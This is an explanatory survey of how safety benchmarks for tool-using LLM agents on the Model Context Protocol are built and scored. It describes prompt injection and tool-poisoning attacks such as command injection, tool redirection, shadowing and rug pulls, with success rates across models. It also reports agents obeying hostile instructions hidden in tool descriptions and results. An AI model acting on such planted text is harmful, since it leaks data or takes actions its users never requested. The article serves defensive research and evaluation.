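# Safety evaluation of tool-using LLM agents in multi-turn, multi-server workflows: how the benchmarks are built and what they measure

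## Tool-using agents, tool servers and the parts of a safety test

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that runs in a loop, where it can call external tools and read their results. The tools may search a mailbox, edit files, query a database or make a payment. A safety benchmark for such agents is a set of test tasks with fixed scoring rules. A researcher gives the agent a task that takes many steps, often across several services, and records whether it does something unsafe, such as emailing a password to a stranger or switching off an approval rule. In some tests, an attacker has planted misleading text where the agent will read it. In others, the user asks for something harmful. There are also tests with no attack, where the harm comes from the agent's own mistakes.

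Earlier safety tests for language models judged the model's answer, which is a poor guide to what an agent has done. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Boiling the Frog*, a benchmark set in a simulated office, that a model may write a safe-sounding message while it weakens an approval rule or falsifies a training record. Actions are also harder to undo than answers. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) observe in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* that an operator can filter out a harmful sentence but can't take back a sent email.

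### The agent loop

A language model only produces output, usually text. It cannot open a file or send an email. A second program, the host, does that, and one pass through the loop goes as follows:

1. The host assembles the model's input, which developers call the context: standing instructions, the user's message, a list of available tools and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model produces either ordinary text for the user or a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments.
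3. The host parses the request and checks it against its permissions. It then executes the call, or blocks it and returns an error.
4. The host adds the result to the context and runs the model again.

The loop ends when the model produces an answer without a tool call, or when the host reaches a limit on steps or time.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, write the model's part of this as *a*ₜ ~ π(· | *c*(*s*ₜ)), where *s*ₜ is the full state of the run at step *t*, *c* is the host's rule for turning that state into context, and π is the model, which assigns a probability to each possible output *a*ₜ. The model receives only *c*(*s*ₜ). If the host shortens a long history and drops the user's instruction to ask before deleting anything, that instruction has no further effect on the run. Text from an attacker's web page, once the host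 includes it in the context, can affect the next output as readily as the user's words can.

### How MCP connects an agent to its tools

Many agents find and call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. The current version of the specification came out on 28 July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026), and the project plans to publish the next one on 30 March 2027.

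The standard has three roles. The host is the application that the user works with. A server is a program that offers tools, and it may run on the user's machine or remotely. For each server, the host creates a client, a component that connects it to that server. The developer guide (Model Context Protocol, 2026) gives the code editor Visual Studio Code as an example of a host. The editor runs two clients when it connects to a remote server for the error-tracking service Sentry and a local server for the file system.

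To learn what tools a server offers, the client sends it a `tools/list` request. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema of its parameters. *Tools* (2026), a chapter of the Model Context Protocol specification, gives the example of a tool named `get_weather`, which has a one-line description and one required parameter, the location. When the model outputs a call to this tool for New York, the client sends a `tools/call` message to the server, which returns the weather report as text.

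The host combines the tool lists of all connected servers into one registry for the model. Hosts with many servers can instead load tool descriptions as needed, which the MCP project calls progressive tool discovery. In both cases, a description becomes part of the model's input once the host loads it, even if the agent never calls the tool. A server's developer therefore writes some of what the model reads, and an attacker can put misleading instructions in a description. Security researchers call this technique tool poisoning.

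Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), another chapter of the specification, states that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The host keeps the full history and handles "context aggregation across clients". Text from the mail server and the database server is therefore combined in the model's context, not on either server, because a task such as looking up a customer and then writing to her requires the model to have both.

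Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, treat this as a design weakness because the context mixes output from all servers without recording where each piece came from, so a response from one server can lead to a call on another. They analysed the December 2024 version. The 2026 version deprecates one feature they criticised, "sampling", which let a server request text from the host's model. It still leaves the host to combine contexts.

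The specification contains safeguards, though many are recommendations. A person should always be able to deny a tool call, and hosts should show users a tool's inputs before sending them. An automated benchmark has no such person unless its designers simulate one. The 2026 version removed sessions from the protocol. A server that has to keep data between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, now returns an identifier that the model has to copy into the next call, so more of a task's state passes through the context than before.

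### User turns and agent steps

Suppose a user asks an agent to find last month's invoice from the printing firm and send it to accounting. The agent searches the mailbox, opens the invoice and sends it, then reports that it has finished. That is one user turn with three agent steps, each consisting of a model output, a tool call and a result. If the user then asks the agent to delete the original message, that request begins a second user turn, perhaps with only one step.

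Benchmark papers use "multi-turn" to refer to either agent steps or user messages. *MCP-SafetyBench* (Zong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses it for runs of up to 20 agent steps under a single user request. Bisconti and colleagues use it for a series of user messages, in scenarios of 4 to 20 turns that start with harmless edits and later include a risky request. *HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) delivers each task in exactly three user messages.

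Tables comparing benchmarks also use "multi-turn" inconsistently. Bisconti and colleagues list Agent-SafetyBench, a suite of 2,000 test cases, as multi-turn because they count long runs of steps as well as dialogue. Bai and colleagues list it as not multi-turn. Long runs of steps and long dialogues test different things, so a good score on one is no evidence about the other. More steps give an attacker more tool results in which to hide an instruction, and they give the agent more chances to make an error that later steps build on. A dialogue with many user messages tests whether an agent will agree, after a stretch of ordinary work, to something it might have refused at the start.

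### Task, environment, attack and scorer

A safety test needs a task for the agent, an environment to do it in, an attack or some other hazard, and a scorer that decides afterwards what happened. In the invoice example, the task is the user's request, and the environment is a mailbox that holds the invoice and a fake payroll file. The attack is a line the test's designer adds to the invoice, telling the reader to forward the payroll file to an outside address. The scorer checks the outgoing mail.

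That line is a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material the agent reads, which the agent may follow as if it came from the user. Many authors call this *indirect* prompt injection to distinguish it from a malicious request that the user types. It works because the model receives the user's request and the invoice's text through the same channel.

A hazard can arise without an attacker. Li and colleagues sorted their 40 benchmarks by the source of pressure towards unsafe behaviour. The source was content in the environment in 13 benchmarks, other agents in 9, the task's incentives in 8, the agent's tendencies in 6 and a user's harmful request in 4.

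Each of the 128 cases in *HarnessRisk* consists of a harmless user task, a starting state for files and services, a set of tools and its own scoring criteria. The attacker's instruction is in something the agent will come across during the task, such as a setup guide, a plugin's metadata or a stored note. The software rebuilds the starting state before every run so that damage from one run doesn't affect later ones. Payments, messages and deployments go to mock services, and the agent has no access to the real internet.

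Most such tests summarise their results with two rates. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker's goal is reached, though benchmarks differ in exactly what counts as reaching it. The task success rate (TSR), sometimes called utility, is the share of all runs in which the agent completes the user's task.

An agent can send the invoice to accounting and the payroll file to the attacker in the same run, so the two rates need not add up to 100%. Bai and colleagues found that this happened often. With the model Kimi K2.6 in OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, agents completed 97.1% of tasks while 80.9% of attacks succeeded, so the agent must have done both in more than three quarters of the runs. A user who checked only whether the task was finished would have missed the attack. Reporting both rates is still uncommon. In the survey by Li and colleagues,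 24 of the 40 benchmarks measure safety alone, so a careful agent scores much like one that does nothing.

### Whose result is it?

Headlines and leaderboards tend to attach an ASR to a model. Bisconti and colleagues describe the tested system instead as

S = (M, H, E),

where M is the model, H the harness and E the environment. The harness is the host as set up for the test. It fixes which tools the model can request, what permissions apply, how the host handles errors and retries, and what it keeps in memory. The environment is the world that the tool calls act on: files, databases, web pages, accounts. A model without write access cannot corrupt a file, and no agent can leak a password that the environment does not contain, so all three parts have a hand in the number.

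*HarnessRisk* gives the clearest measurement of the harness's share. Bai and colleagues ran four models in three agent programs on the same 128 cases, with three runs per case. The attack success rates were as follows.

| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 26.8% | 14.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 12.6% | 23.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 37.3% | 65.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 55.2% | 65.6% |

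GLM-5.2 is the safest of the four models in Nanobot but only the third safest in OpenClaw, where its ASR is more than four times as high. Repeated runs of the same pairing differed by only a few points, so chance does not explain the gap. The ranking is partly consistent, since Kimi K2.6 comes last in every column. The table does not isolate the cause of the differences, because the three programs differ in tools, permissions and memory at once.

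Other comparisons show smaller or less certain effects. Bisconti and colleagues moved their scenarios from their own minimal harness to commercial and open-source ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite hardly changed, going from 92.9% to 91.0%. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 20.5% to 24.4% in Claude Code, which may well be chance because the original run had only 156 scored cases. GPT-5.3 Codex fell from 23.1% to 3.8% in OpenAI's Codex harness, but there it also rarely made the harmless edits users asked for, so the drop is weak evidence of better judgement.

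In *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), a study of compliance with banking rules, one model ranked first when a reviewer checked its work and last when it could reach the bank's policy only by searching. But the margins between models next to each other in the ranking were within statistical error, and the test for whether harness effects differ by model fell just short of significance (p = 0.07).

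Zhang and colleagues make the corresponding argument about ability. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of programming skill, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, while the scores of six leading models in the standard harness were all within 4.9 points of each other. They accept two ways of comparing models fairly. One is to run every model in a single, published harness, which gives a clean ranking for that harness only. The other is to vary both models and harnesses, then report how much of the variation in scores comes from each and how often the ranking flips. The second requires far more runs, and most safety benchmarks do the first or describe the harness only partly.

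A published safety score therefore applies to the particular setup that was tested. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) asks authors to report safety outcomes for the pair of model and harness, under a stated environment. Based on tests with scientific agents, *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) recommends that developers repeat the safety test whenever they change the model, its instructions, its tools or the logic that connects them. Few deployed agents go long without one of these changes, so a score soon becomes out of date even if the model stays the same.

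### Benchmarks before 2025

Four early benchmarks set the pattern for later ones. The figures here come from Li and colleagues and are for models that are now several generations old. ToolEmu, by Ruan and colleagues, used GPT-4 to imitate tool responses in 144 test cases, and human reviewers confirmed 68.8% of the failures found as real risks. InjecAgent, by Zhan and colleagues, contains 1,054 cases of indirect prompt injection, to which GPT-4 was vulnerable 24% of the time, or 47% with a strengthened attack. AgentDojo, by Debenedetti and colleagues, combines 97 ordinary tasks in areas such as email and banking with 629 security cases, and measures task completion as well as attacks. In AgentHarm, by Andriushchenko and colleagues, the user openly asks for harm, such as fraud, and GPT-4o completed roughly half of the tasks without a jailbreak.

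Li and colleagues later ran twelve models on three of these benchmarks (all but ToolEmu) and on ODCV-Bench, in which a performance target gives the agent a reason to break rules. They measured agreement among the four rankings with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), and got 0.10 (p = 0.94). Four benchmarks are too few to prove that no common ranking exists. The disagreement also doesn't necessarily mean that any of the benchmarks is wrong, since a model that refuses an open request for fraud may still obey an instruction hidden in an email.

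## Choosing a threat model and building a test case

Before building any tests, a benchmark's designer has to choose a threat model, which is a description of who the attacker is, what they can change, what they want, and whether they can try again after seeing how the agent responds.

In one MCP-SafetyBench case, a user asks an agent about holdings in Johnson & Johnson (ticker JNJ). A finance tool has a doctored description, and the agent calls it with TSLA, Tesla's ticker. Zong and colleagues point out that the agent plans the task correctly but still looks up the wrong company. They put this attack in a tool server, but other parties could have caused the same wrong lookup.

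### Who is hostile

If the server is hostile, the model's context contains both the user's request for JNJ and a description that steers the call towards TSLA. The model has enough information to notice the conflict, so the test measures whether it notices and then follows the user.

A hostile host could change the request to ask about TSLA before the model received it. The model would see an ordinary question about Tesla, so even a perfectly careful model would look up the wrong company. An attack like this mainly tests the software around the model. Some host-side attacks in MCP-SafetyBench instead alter a tool's output, which a model might catch by comparing it with another source.

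The attacker may also be an outsider who controls neither the server nor the host, but has written text on a web page that an honest search server returns. The model can't easily tell this text from text that a hostile server's developer wrote, since both arrive as tool results. The two attacks need different remedies, though, because checking servers before installing them can keep out a hostile server but doesn't stop an honest one from returning an outsider's text.

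A hostile user can openly ask the agent to expose someone's credentials or change files that should stay as they are, and the test measures whether the agent refuses. Without an attacker, the agent might still confuse two tickers. The user would get the same wrong figures, but the test would measure reliability.

Zong and colleagues also ran a control with no attacker to check whether models were too cautious. They added warnings about danger and sensitive information to the descriptions of harmless repository tools, then tested GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Grok-4 and Qwen3-235B. All four models still used the tools. GPT-5 and Grok-4 made new repositories private as a precaution, while the other two kept the default settings.

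Published labels don't always identify the hostile party. One of MCP-SafetyBench's "user-side" attack types involves an outsider who plants false material in public data that the agent later retrieves. Another covers people who use a needlessly powerful tool for a simple job, which requires no ill will. Li and colleagues' survey assigns each benchmark to a single source of pressure and puts MCP-SafetyBench under the agent's environment, although a quarter of the benchmark's cases are in the host or the user's request.

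Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-DPT*, avoid part of this problem by sorting attacks according to which of six components could stop them first: the model's developer, the host, the client, the server, the network connection, or the registry from which people obtain servers. They find that existing defences concentrate on tools and leave gaps in the host, the network connection and the supply of servers. Their scheme shows readers of benchmark results who would have to fix a problem, which an ASR alone does not.

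### What the attacker can change and what it wants

A threat model should specify what the attacker can do as well as who it is. *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does this for VERA, their system for generating and running safety tests. The attacker can write the user's messages and read the agent's replies and tool calls. It cannot change the model, its standing instructions, the agent program or the internal code of the tools.

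VERA turns each scenario into three variants. The benign variant has no hostile content and tests whether the agent can do the ordinary task. In the "single-channel" variant, the user is hostile but tool results are unaltered. In the "multi-channel" variant, the user is hostile and the attacker's text is added to the results of selected tool calls or replaces them.

Because the three variants share a scenario, differences between their results are easier to attribute to the attacker's powers than differences between unrelated tasks. In the multi-channel setting, where the user is hostile and the tool results are altered, average attack success rates reached 93.9% across the agent programs OpenClaw, Hermes, Codex and Claude Code. This figure doesn't estimate the risk to an honest user with one malicious email in the inbox, because no VERA variant combines an honest user with altered tool results.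 AgentDojo and InjecAgent are closer matches for that situation.

Zong and colleagues divide attacks by the attacker's aim into disruption, which is meant to make the task fail, and stealth, which is meant to make something else happen without the user noticing. Their percentages work out to 114 disruption cases and 131 stealth cases. An agent that stops work when it notices something odd can defeat a stealthy data theft. Stopping during a disruption attack prevents the particular action the attacker wanted, but the user still gets no result.

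Other benchmarks restrict the attacker's aims to serious harm. The Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, which the security firm Gray Swan built with AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes, counts only attempts to cause irreversible damage, such as leaking private data, deleting data or making an unintended payment. An ASR of 5% on this benchmark therefore represents much more serious harm than 5% on a test that also counts minor errors, such as a wrong stock ticker.

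### Which MCP benchmarks cover what

Zong et al. compare MCP-SafetyBench with five other benchmarks for MCP agents. SafeMCP (Fang et al.) covers risks from third-party services, and MCPTox (Wang et al.) focuses on tool poisoning. MCIP-bench (Jing et al.) derives its cases from existing collections of tool calls. MCP-AttackBench (Xing et al.) has more than 70,000 attack samples, and MCPSecBench (Yang et al.) has 17 types of attack.

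The table gives their ratings. The last row is for MSB, another MCP attack benchmark, which they left out of their comparison.

| Benchmark | Server attacks | Host attacks | User attacks | Real servers | Multi-step tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeMCP | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| MCPTox | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| MCIP-bench | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| MCP-AttackBench | yes | no | yes | no | no |
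| MCPSecBench | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| MCP-SafetyBench | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| MSB | not rated | not rated | not rated | not rated | not rated |

MSB fits these columns poorly. According to Rostamzadeh and colleagues, it classifies attacks by the stage of tool use at which they act: planning, execution, or response handling. One hostile server could act at all three.

Zong and colleagues drew up the comparison in the MCP-SafetyBench paper and chose its columns. Only their own benchmark has a "yes" in every column. A column for sample size would favour MCP-AttackBench, and they count 45 subject areas in MCPTox and 5 in MCP-SafetyBench. The table has no column for attacks on the network connection, although they acknowledge that MCPSecBench includes some. Rostamzadeh and colleagues made a similar table for their own work, in which several rows have a tick only in their own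 column.

At least one rating is open to dispute. Zong and colleagues give MCPSecBench a "no" for real-world integration, while Rostamzadeh and colleagues describe it as testing attacks against real-world tools. The two groups may use different standards for what counts as real.

Counts of attack types are similarly hard to compare. Zong and colleagues count 17 types in MCPSecBench in one table, but in another they find that it covers 8 of the 20 types in their own list. The other nine fall outside that list because they drew it up for their own purposes, merging some categories and excluding attacks that aren't specific to MCP. The lower count therefore doesn't mean that MCPSecBench is narrow. MCP-SafetyBench covers all 20 types because it was built from the list.

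A realistic test needs more than real servers. Li and colleagues graded the environments of the 40 benchmarks in their survey, which goes up to March 2026. Only five run agents in containers (isolated systems with real software) or against live services: AgentDojo, ODCV-Bench, OpenAgentSafety, ST-WebAgentBench and WASP. MCP-SafetyBench isn't one of them, although it uses real MCP servers. Another 34 use sandboxes, where agents call real or artificial tools under more restricted conditions. The remaining benchmark, ToolEmu, uses imitated tools.

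The survey also recorded what agents could do. In 26 of the 40 benchmarks, they had a fixed, limited set of tools. Seven offered open-ended tools such as a command line, six added long-range planning with memory, and one allowed only text. AgentHarm, for example, provides 104 artificial tools, while agents in ODCV-Bench can run shell commands. Li and colleagues argue that limited tools make it hard to distinguish a safe agent from one that lacks the means to do harm.

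### How MCP-SafetyBench builds a case

Zong and colleagues presented MCP-SafetyBench at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. Its ordinary tasks come from MCP-Universe, an earlier benchmark that measures how well agents work with real MCP servers. The researchers adapted each task into a clean baseline and specified an output format that software can check. They then added exactly one attack. They write the finished case as

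τ = (*G*, *C*, *T*, *A*),

where *G* is the user's goal, *C* is the context, *T* is the set of available tools and *A* is the attack. In the stock example, *G* is the information about Johnson & Johnson, *T* includes the finance server's tools, and *A* is the change to a tool's description.

The attacker's position determines which part of the baseline case the researchers change. They alter a tool's description or code for a server attack, the way the host handles messages for a host attack, and the text of the request for a user attack. The rest of the case stays the same.

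The researchers wrote short attack templates and had Cursor, an AI code editor, generate candidate attacks from them. People then reviewed the candidates and kept those that seemed plausible and feasible. This fills 20 categories quickly, but it doesn't establish that the chosen attacks are the strongest of their kind, so a low success rate for one type may mean either that models resist it well or that the examples were weak.

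Each case comes with two automatic checkers, one for the user's task and one for the attack. When GPT-4o ran the stock example, the task checker recorded a failure and the attack checker a success. Other models behaved differently in the same situation:

- Gemini 2.5 Flash also made the call with the wrong ticker, so the attack succeeded and the task failed.
- Kimi K2 detected a risk and refused to call any tool. The attack failed, but so did the task.
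- Grok-4 noticed the attack and used the correct ticker, so the task succeeded and the attack failed.

An ASR alone would rate Kimi K2 and Grok-4 equally here, although only Grok-4 gave the user the right information.

Limiting each task to one attack makes the outcome easier to interpret. If the agent completes the clean task but fails the altered one, the attack is the likely reason, though random variation between runs could also explain it. GPT-5's task success fell from 45.9% without attacks to 15.9% with them. The design doesn't test how attacks combine, for example when a misleading tool description makes an agent more receptive to a later message. Attack types are also hard to compare because they come with different tasks, and a type's success rate could be high or low only because its tasks were long or difficult.

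The benchmark has 245 cases in five domains. Financial analysis, location navigation and web search have 53 each, and repository management has 56. Browser automation has 30, because its interactive tasks were harder to build. The attacker's position is the server in 183 cases, the host in 30 and the user in 32.

Zong and colleagues defend the emphasis on servers by pointing out that agents often have to trust many third-party tools. That is reasonable, but they don't base the proportions on data about how often such attacks occur, and the proportions affect the average ASR. The average across all 13 models is about 40%. Giving the three positions equal weight would raise it to around 50%, because host attacks succeeded far more often than the others.

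Some of the 20 attack types have very few cases. Every model's published success rate is either 0% or 100% on identity spoofing and on misuse of excessive privileges, which suggests that each type has only one case. The rates for the other types imply between 2 and 31 cases, and the implied numbers add up exactly to the published totals for servers, hosts and users. A claim that all models are vulnerable to identity spoofing would rest on one test case. Command injection, the largest group with 31 cases, provides much better evidence.

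VERA automates more of the construction. Feng and colleagues begin with the harm to be tested, where Zong and colleagues begin with an ordinary task. An AI system searches the research literature and builds three lists: harmful outcomes, methods of attack, and settings such as email or code hosting. It adds a new category only if at least five papers or attack scenarios support it. Another model combines one entry from each list into a specific violation, for example the exposure of a repository's protected credentials. The researchers write the finished case as

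σ = ⟨*g*, *s*₀, *V*⟩,

where *g* is the violation, *s*₀ is the starting state of the environment and *V* is a program that checks whether the violation occurred.

A language model writes both the starting state and the checking program, but the software saves them and reuses them unchanged in every run. The collection released with VERA has 1,600 cases in 124 risk categories, more than six times as many cases as MCP-SafetyBench. But if the model gets a violation wrong when it sets up a case, it may repeat the mistake in the program that checks for it. Human review of a sample would help show how often this happens.

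### Fixed and adaptive attackers

Every model in MCP-SafetyBench faces the same prepared attacks. This makes the comparison fair and easy to repeat, but it doesn't measure how well a model resists an attacker who rewords a failed attack and tries again, as a real one might. Developers can also train new models to resist published attacks, so a fixed test tends to get easier over time.

Zong and colleagues ran a small experiment with GPT-4.1 on financial tasks to test whether attackers succeed more often when they can insert more text. Attack success varied between 40% and 60%, with no steady trend as the text got longer. All the reported rates are multiples of ten, so the test may have had as few as ten cases, and a 20-point difference would then be only two cases. Varying the length also doesn't test an attacker who adapts to the agent's behavior. VERA includes such an attacker, using a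 separate AI agent that plays the hostile user and chooses its next message after seeing what the tested agent has done.

Some of the most detailed figures on repeated attacks come from system cards, in which developers describe a new model and its test results. Developers vary in how much they disclose. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 gave scores on injection benchmarks, but didn't break down attack success rates by kind of agent or show how they rise with repeated attempts.

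Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July, tests several models with a fixed set of attacks and then with an optimised attacker. This makes it still useful, although Anthropic has since released newer models, including Claude Mythos 5.2, whose card Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed in November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

The fixed set is the IPI benchmark. Participants in a red-teaming competition, where people try to make AI systems misbehave, wrote attacks for 28 scenarios involving coding, computer use and other tools. The organisers' final set has 1,130 attacks that worked well across different models. The card reports the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in a given number of attempts. For Opus 5, it was 0.2% with one attempt and 2.0% with 15. The corresponding figures were 0.5% and 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and 3.1% and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6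 Sol.

These rates rise more slowly than they would if all attempts were equally likely to succeed. With an independent chance *p* each time, the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

For *p* = 3.1% and *k* = 15, this gives about 38%, almost twice the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol. A likely explanation is that the model's weaknesses are concentrated in certain scenarios, where an attacker may succeed quickly, while in others 15 attempts achieve little. The single-attempt rate alone is therefore not enough to calculate the risk from repeated attacks.

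The comparison between companies has limits. Anthropic helped build the benchmark and ran the tests. It tested its own models without additional safeguards and other companies' models through their public services, which may have had additional safeguards, so this difference wouldn't favour Claude. Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't comparable with the rest because it was one of the targets in the competition that produced the attacks.

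Attacks succeeded much more often against older models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, a single strong attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases. The rate was 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. These figures don't measure progress between Opus 4.5 and Opus 5 because the attacks were different. Anthropic has since dropped one older benchmark from its cards because Claude models were scoring at or near the maximum.

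For coding agents, Anthropic also used Shade, a Gray Swan tool that improves its attacks through search and reinforcement learning. It made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success. All four models used extended thinking, writing out their reasoning before acting. "Probes" are an additional safeguard that checks tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them.

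| Model | Attempts | Scenarios | Attempts, with probes | Scenarios, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 2.09% | 15 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 8 of 40 | 0.41% | 11 of 40 |

For Opus 5, 0.56% corresponds to about 45 successes in 8,000 attempts, but spread over almost a third of the scenarios. The share of scenarios matters more to a company worried about a persistent attacker, since one success may be enough to steal its data. But scenario counts are less stable than the percentages. For Mythos 5, the number of scenarios with a success rose from 8 to 11 when Anthropic added the probes as a safeguard. The probes probably didn't make the model more vulnerable, since chance can easily move the count by three when there are so few successes.

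The Shade test is only partly adaptive for the newest models, because the attacker was trained on these 40 scenarios against earlier models before Anthropic used it on the new ones. An attacker trained directly against Opus 5 might find weaknesses that the older models didn't have. Some of the improvement over Opus 4.8 could therefore come from the attacker being better suited to older models, although the difference is large and Opus 5 also did better on the IPI benchmark.

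Opus 5 did better still in browsers, where The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 scenarios. If those scenarios are a fair sample, that result is statistically compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3%. It also applies only to browsers, and the coding results show that the same model can be more vulnerable elsewhere.

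Anthropic calls its threat model for these optimised attacks "deliberately permissive". Real attackers usually don't know the details of the target system, and many failed attempts might give them away. On this view, the rates overstate the danger to any particular user. But Anthropic also notes in the same card that one malicious text on a public page can reach every agent that reads it. This attacker doesn't need repeated attempts on the same target. If a single attempt succeeds 0.2% of the time and 10,000 agents read the page, about 20 of them would follow the instruction.

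## Attacks that come through a tool server

A hostile server can mislead an agent at four points. The host loads the server's tool descriptions before the agent calls any of its tools. The model then chooses between its tools and similar ones from other servers. When the agent calls one of the server's tools, the server controls the result. Later, the server's developer can change a tool that has worked properly for months.

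The table sorts MCP-SafetyBench's eleven types of server attack by these four points. The averages cover the 13 models that Zong and colleagues tested, and the case counts are derived from the rates they published.

| Point of attack | Type | What it tests | Cases | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | Parameter poisoning | Does the agent keep the values the user gave? | 18 | 19.2% |
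| Description | Command injection | Does it run a system command that the task doesn't need? | 31 | 20.1% |
| Description | File system poisoning | Does it make file changes that nobody requested? | 7 | 12.1% |
| Description | Network request poisoning | Does it contact an attacker's address? | 6 | 7.7% |
| Description | Function dependency injection | Does it call a fake "required" helper tool? | 23 | 36.1% |
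| Description | Tool shadowing | Does one tool's description change how it uses another? | 21 | 33.0% |
| Choice | Tool redirection | Does it switch to a different tool for an invented reason? | 11 | 70.6% |
| Choice | Function overlapping | Does it confuse a malicious tool with a trusted one? | 23 | 50.2% |
| Choice | Preference manipulation | Does advertising language sway its choice? | 22 | 47.6% |
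| Result | Function return injection | Does it obey instructions in a tool's result? | 14 | 42.3% |
| Later change | Rug pull | Does it go on trusting a tool that has turned malicious? | 7 | 44.0% |

Zong and colleagues report an average success rate of 33.53% for server-side attacks. That figure matches the average of ten of the eleven types, leaving out preference manipulation, which they seem to have averaged with the user attacks. Including it raises the average to 34.80%. Rates for individual types range from under 8% to over 70%.

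### Descriptions the model reads before any call

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) built *MCPXKIT*, a toolkit that covers 31 types of MCP attack, and found that agents often rely on a tool's description rather than on what the tool does.

Zong and colleagues class tool redirection and the first five types in the table as tool poisoning. Without redirection, the poisoning attacks succeed only 19.05% of the time on average. The success rate of command injection varies most between models, from 3.23% for Claude 4.0 Sonnet and Kimi K2 to 83.87% for o4-mini. The attack worked on o4-mini in 26 of 31 cases, but in only 10 each on GPT-5 and Grok-4, the next most vulnerable models. Leaving out o4-mini lowers the average success rate of command injection from 20.1% to 14.8%. The model was not unusually vulnerable in general, since none of the parameter-poisoning attacks worked on it.

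The same models did far worse on a smaller test of poisoned tools. *When the Manual Lies* (2026) describes 32 cases in which an agent runs in an isolated container and a script then checks for traces of the malicious action. In the cases that involve running commands, attacks succeeded 98% of the time against GPT-4o and 96% against Claude 4 Sonnet. In MCP-SafetyBench, command injection succeeded against the same models 16.13% and 3.23% of the time. The two tests differ in agent program, tasks and attack wording, and it isn't clear which difference matters most, but a model's rate for command injection evidently depends heavily on whose examples the researchers use.

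*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tests poisoned tool descriptions on a larger scale, using 353 genuine tools from 45 real servers. In each test, the model received the full list of tools from one server, plus a fake tool with a poisoned description, and then a harmless user request. The attacker's action always had to be something a genuine tool on the server could do, so the agent never needed to call the fake one. Language models drafted the cases from examples, and the researchers checked them by hand. The paper reports 1,348 cases in total, but its counts for the three kinds of attack add up to 1,497.

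In one kind of attack, a tool offers something the user wants, such as the current time, but includes an instruction to do something harmful with another tool first. A second kind is disguised as a background process and sets a rule, for example that the agent must read a private key before any file operation. A third changes one argument of a genuine call, such as the recipient of an email. Changing an argument succeeded most often, at 46.7%, and the background rule least often, at 26.7%.

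The average attack success rate (ASR) across 20 model settings was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for o1-mini. Models rarely detected the attacks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in less than 3% of cases. When an attack failed, the model had usually carried on with the user's request. The ASR does not distinguish a model that ignores a poisoned description by luck or inattention from one that recognises the danger, although luck or inattention may not protect a model against a better-written attack.

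Wang and colleagues also showed that an attack's success depends heavily on how it is written. They took attack texts from InjecAgent, which were written for tool results, and put them in tool descriptions. Against Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on, these texts succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for MCPTox's own attacks. Wang and colleagues suggest that a tool result gets more weight because it is the newest text in the context, while a description is one of many. To be effective, an attack in a description therefore also has to specify when the agent should act and give a plausible reason. A benchmark that reuses attacks written for another channel could make a vulnerable model look safe.

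They conclude that more capable models are often easier to attack because they follow instructions better. Their strongest evidence is that switching on reasoning raised the ASR of all four Qwen3 models they tested, for example from 14.0% to 41.8% for the 8B model. ASR did not rise steadily with model size, however. With reasoning on, it was lower for the 14B model (27.1%) than for the 8B model, and lower for the 235B model than for the 32B model. Zong and colleagues found no significant difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models. Results from newer models further weaken the general claim, since a later study, discussed below, shows that some of the most capable ones now have very low ASRs on tool poisoning.

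### Choosing between similar tools

In a tool redirection attack, the attacker rewrites a tool's description so that the agent uses an unrelated or more powerful tool, and gives a pretext such as maintenance. This is the most successful server attack in MCP-SafetyBench, with an average success rate of 70.63%. It worked on GPT-5 in 5 of 11 cases and on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 10 of 11.

The redirection attack probably succeeds because a redirected call looks like ordinary tool use. Real services go down for maintenance, and a well-designed agent should switch to a replacement. The new call has a valid format and goes to a tool on the agent's list. A request to run a system command while the agent is looking up a share price is much easier to recognise as out of place.

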